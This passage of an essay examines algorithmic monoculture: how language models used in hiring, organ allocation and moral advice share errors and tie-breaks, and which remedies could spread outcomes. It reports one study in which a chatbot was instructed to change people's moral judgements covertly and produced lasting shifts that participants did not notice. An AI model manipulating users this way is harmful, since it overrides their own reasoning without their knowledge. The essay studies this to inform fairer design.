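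When there are more applicants than jobs, somebody has to go without under any tie-break. The complaint is that one arbitrary rule places all the losses on the same people.

### How often systems reject the same people

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this formally in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how often different systems exclude the same people, and their results supported the idea that shared components make this more common. They did not study language models specifically.

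*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different language models make different mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

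They then had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 employers, the share of applicants whom nobody interviews depends on how the employers rank them:

- If they rank applicants at random and independently, it is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.
- If each uses a language model picked at random, it is about 20 per cent.
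- If all use the same model, it is 75 per cent, because they all interview the same people.

Some of these applicants may be unsuitable, so the 20 per cent does not measure arbitrary exclusion. Employers whose first choices go elsewhere will also move down their lists. When Kim and colleagues simulated a whole market, with 60 applicants and 30 employers hiring one person each, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better on average when all employers shared a single model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose among them.

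In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied a situation closer to Maya's. They showed ten models a vacancy and two applicants, both generated from the same distribution of skills, degrees and job histories, and asked which one to interview. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin flip, about 1 per cent of applicants (11 in 1,024) would be excluded.

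The models excluded 5.6 per cent of applicants before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, and 17.3 per cent after it. Most of the increase seems to come from greater agreement about qualifications, since measures of how well an applicant matched the job explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in choices before post-training and 16.5 per cent after it. Employers could defend that part of the increase, but they would find it much harder to defend the part due to age. The models excluded 20.1 per cent of the older applicants and 14.5 per cent of the younger ones.

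All such figures depend on how much agreement we would expect from independent systems. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of easy questions and 10 per cent of hard ones correctly, and half the questions are hard. They will be right or wrong together on 82 per cent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if neither influences the other. If we knew only that each model is right half the time overall, we might expect 50 per cent.

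Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-analysed the data on multiple-choice questions, allowing for difficulty in this way. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But a question counts as hard when many models get it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share can look like difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation, but a correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

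The statistical explanation makes no practical difference to an applicant whom every employer rejects. But it affects how the employers can defend the rejections, because employers who all reject a clearly weaker applicant have a justification that they lack when they all apply the same arbitrary tie-break.

### What breaks a tie in current models

Few of these studies isolate cases where several answers are equally acceptable. Parikh (2026) did so in *The One-Word Census*, giving 105 models 96 short, trivial prompts eight times each. When told "Name a tree", the models answered oak 95 per cent of the time. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. Comparable human data existed for 20 categories, and in 18 of them the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

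If ten models each answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time, all ten would give that answer about 60 per cent of the time. Even the less common answers were alike. When models gave a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent of their answers were mustard. Word frequency doesn't explain the favourites, since only 14 categories had a favourite that was also the most widely used word among the answers given. In three families of open models, Parikh traced most of the convergence to supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It does no harm if every model picks oak, but the result suggests that an instruction to "just pick one" will not produce independent picks.

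In moral questions, the order of the options can act as a tie-break. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers reflecting different cultures, and rotated the answers through all ten positions. It classed the effect of position as negligible, but when models picked the answer associated with Confucian Asia, that answer was listed first 15.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected if position had no effect. Rotation evens this out in an experiment, but a product that always lists its options in the same order could favour the first one in every decision.

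Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias that included an "unknown" option. Reordering the options barely changed how often the model abstained overall, but it switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8 per cent of the questions. A system meant to report gaps could likewise report or miss one depending on where "neither is better" appears in its list of options.

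*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment, which ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Someone who answers "yes" to "do you approve?" should answer "no" to "do you oppose?". Huang separately varied the question, the order of the answers and their labels, and measured the bias from each on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias.

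With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of strength 0.70 toward the word "no" and one of 0.21 toward the answer printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no bias in the ordinary yes-or-no test. But when the answers had neutral labels such as A and B, it had a bias of 0.42 toward affirming the proposal in the question. Every version tested had at least one such bias, and reasoning changed the biases without removing them.

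Huang models the effect with a formula that shows why it matters most near a tie. Let θ be how strongly a model favours one course of action over the other, which Huang estimated from separate ratings. The probability that the model endorses that course is

p = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here m is the size of the effect of the wording, added when the wording favours the action and subtracted when it doesn't, and s measures how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. Suppose m and s are both 0.1. If θ is 0.5, the preference is clear and the wording makes little difference. The model endorses the action 99.8 per cent of the time under favourable wording and 98.2 per cent under unfavourable wording. If θ is 0, the figures are 73 and 27 per cent, so the wording largely decides the answer when the options are nearly tied.

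Suppose ten employers use a model like this and all copy the same unfavourable wording. Even if each answer is a separate random draw, the chance that all ten reject Maya is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4.3 per cent, roughly 44 times the chance with fair coins.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral judgements across languages and found that the language of the question also affects them. People are sensitive to order and wording too, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether the effects are larger in models. But thousands of copies of a product may all receive a question in the same format, unlike thousands of people.

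Models also vary less than groups of people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and repeated the set 60 times with each model. Human participants chose the less popular patient in 17.3 per cent of their answers, while each of the eight models listed did so in between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent. The models rarely chose a coin flip when offered one.

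One person asked 60 times would probably be consistent too, so low variation is not itself a fault. It matters when one model replaces many human decision-makers. Dickerson and colleagues found that some models preferred the patient with fewer dependents, contrary to most people. A hospital network that relied on such a model would repeatedly turn parents away in cases where some doctors would have chosen them and others would not. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them express more indecision, but they still did not match people's uncertainty. The models in this study are now old, but Huang's and Parikh's results come from much newer ones.

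### Annotators' discretion

Some of these habits may go back to the people whose choices trained the models. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use "alignment discretion" for the freedom that annotators have to decide which answer is better. They took two public datasets of human choices between answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles. They sorted the pairs into three groups:

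- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** two or more principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. Gaps in the ranking are most likely in these pairs, though not every conflict is a gap. The annotator's choice settles each pair, and the data don't include the reason for that choice.

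Even when the principles agreed, annotators chose against them in 28.9 per cent of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent in the Peking University data. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that it is better described as misreading or ignoring the principles. Some of it may reflect mistakes by GPT-4o, which had to judge whether an answer followed a principle as vague as rejecting cruelty.

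Buyl and colleagues compared how people and models settle conflicts between principles. They ranked the principles by how often each one prevailed, then measured the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. On Anthropic's data, two reward models trained on the annotators' choices differed from the annotators on 14 and 21 per cent of pairs. GPT-4o differed on 35 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 on 53 per cent. Yet these three models, from three companies, had broadly similar priorities, with supporting democracy and respecting human rights near the top. A user who checks one model's answer against another's may therefore get the same tie-break from both.

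Buyl and colleagues compare this with the discretion of judges. Courts build precedent case by case, which leaves time for review and correction, but a deployed model can repeat a judgement across millions of conversations at once.

### When the system gives moral advice

An AI that only advises on who gets a job or a kidney affects the outcome only if people listen to it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. This suggests that people were not simply responding to good reasons.

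*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested for longer-lasting effects. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot shifted judgements in the intended direction by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had grown to about 1.0 to 2.1. The control chatbot had no effect, and participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them. The study was small and its chatbot was instructed to persuade, so an ordinary assistant would probably have less effect.

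Even a weak influence can add up if it always points the same way. Suppose a million people face a choice between two incomparable options. Without advice, half would choose each, but one in ten people will follow advice that goes against their leaning. If the system always recommends the first option, 50,000 people switch to it and the split becomes 55 to 45. If its recommendations are evenly divided, about 25,000 people switch in each direction and the split stays the same.

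If developers then trained the next model on people's judgements, the shift could look like independent support for the first option. Fewer people would also try the second option, so society would learn less about what living by it is like. If later argument showed that the favoured view was mistaken, the mistake would be widespread.

A system is right to always recommend A+ over A and to always advise against cruelty, because in each case one option is better. Consistent advice becomes a problem when it favours one contested view and reason leaves the question open. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) makes a similar point about dilemmas between legitimate values, warning that steering models towards a single answer may suppress trade-offs that depend on relationships and culture.

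Chang goes further, arguing, in Cherwell's summary, that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that acting on that distortion at scale becomes misalignment. Her comparison with parents who make all your choices is useful here, because widespread use of one system would be like giving everyone the same parents.

Chang's claim combines two faults that can occur separately. A system could tell every user that A+ and B are incomparable but recommend B every time, which imposes no ranking but pushes everyone toward B. Another system could invent a different ranking for each user, which would mislead them all but leave the overall split between A+ and B unchanged. Whether either system counts as misaligned depends on whether we judge it by its individual choices or by their combined effect, and Chang's claim is most convincing on the second standard.

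The problem is easier to fix in advice than in hiring, because an AI adviser doesn't have to break the tie. It can explain that neither option is better and let the user choose. If the user insists on a recommendation, it can give one and say that it could as easily have recommended the other option.

### Spreading the decisions out

When a system does have to decide, several remedies could reduce the chance that everyone rejects the same person. We can compare them using Maya's ten applications. In every row, five employers reject her on average.

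| How the employers break the tie | Chance that all ten reject Maya |
|---|---|
| One shared rule | 1 in 2 |
| Two independent rules, each used by five employers | 1 in 4 |
| Nine employers keep a default rule and one sets its own | 1 in 4 |
| Five independent rules, each used by two employers | 1 in 32 |
| Ten independent coin flips | 1 in 1,024 |
| A coordinated rota in which exactly five accept her | 0 |

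**Randomising** has the most direct effect. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jain, Creel and Wilson titled "Scarce resource allocations that rely on machine learning should be randomized." Creel and Hellman earlier recommended drawing at random from several programs that are about equally accurate. Suppose two programs each find nine of the ten best applicants, but one misses Alice and the other misses Juan. If all employers use the first program, Alice has no chance. If each of ten employers picks one of the two at random, the chance that all ten miss her is 1 in 1,024.

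The draw must include only acceptable options, and each employer needs its own draw. If a software company flips one coin for Maya and sends the result to all ten employers, the chance that all ten reject her returns to 1 in 2. The draw should come from an ordinary random number generator, since research Parikh cites shows that instruction-tuned models can't be random on request. Choosing randomly once for each hospital and keeping that choice also avoids the losses that copies without a shared memory can cause.

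A rota does even better than independent coin flips. Bone and colleagues suggest a related idea for future work, negatively correlated sampling, in which one choice makes the same choice less likely elsewhere. But employers would have to tell each other whom they had already rejected, which raises concerns about privacy and collusion.

**Using diverse systems** helps only if the systems break ties differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that different providers and architectures are weak evidence of independent errors, which fits Kim and Parikh's results. If Maya buys from ten companies, she might therefore get the protection of only two or three independent rules. Diversity can also reduce accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models, even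 though those models shared more errors than randomly selected ones. Randomising within a gap avoids this loss of accuracy because it chooses only among acceptable options.

**Publishing the rule** doesn't change the odds in the table, but it lets people see the pattern and argue about it. This seems most useful where one public body has to apply one rule. In Wang's organ-allocation example, one possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. If the penalty is published, patients can challenge its size. But if several penalties are equally defensible, choosing a high one makes the same remote patients lose out every time, so the body may need to revise it periodically. Applicants may also tailor themselves to a published rule.

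A rule published by one company still won't show whether others use a similar one. Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators run standard audits measuring how far different firms' biases coincide. Kim and colleagues note that New York City already requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that few studies look at correlations between models or at firms that share models.

**Letting users or institutions set the rule** makes the variation reflect differences in what people value. One hospital's board could choose A+ and another's B, each for reasons it can explain. But many people never change a setting. If nine of the ten employers keep the default, Maya's chance of total rejection is still 1 in 4. A designer can avoid this by having no default and making each institution choose before using the system. The designer should also restrict the choice to acceptable rules, since an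 employer could otherwise use the setting to discriminate.

### Like cases, appeals and repeated attempts

A common objection to random decisions is that like cases deserve like treatment. Buyl and colleagues follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in appealing to this principle, and argue that discretion should produce consistency. If a coin flip decides which of two equally good applicants is accepted, the rejected one may feel wronged.

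But a fair lottery does treat the two applicants alike, because it gives them the same chance. A fixed arbitrary rule favors the same applicant every time for an irrelevant reason. Creel and Hellman add that cases are alike only relative to a purpose, so the principle doesn't require two employers with different purposes to agree about Maya.

The objection is stronger within a single institution. If a benefits office pays one family and refuses another in the same position, the refused family can reasonably expect an explanation, and "you lost the draw" may not satisfy them. The office should apply one rule to all if the money can cover everyone, but otherwise a lottery may be the fairest way to share it. Institutions can each be consistent and still differ from one another, as when each hospital keeps its own policy.

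Random decisions can also be hard to contest, because someone who loses a coin toss can't point to faulty reasoning behind the result. They can still challenge the decision to hold a draw, for instance by arguing that they were clearly the better applicant. For this they need a record of the options, the reasons for treating the options as a gap, the odds and the result. A fixed arbitrary rule offers no better grounds for appeal, although it is easier to check that someone followed it.

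The last difficulty is that people can try again. If each attempt has an even chance of success, someone who applies to the same employer five times has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The employer can prevent this by making one draw for each applicant and keeping the result, although someone might still reapply under another name.

Applying to many different employers is harder to object to, since randomising protects Maya by giving her a new chance with each one. But it favours people with the time and money to apply often. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. Limiting the number of applications would reduce this advantage but also give each person fewer chances.

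A manager who dislikes Maya could also cheat by rerunning the draw until it rejects her and then blaming chance. The result alone would not reveal this, because a fair draw could have rejected her too. The record therefore has to include every draw, and someone other than the manager has to keep it.
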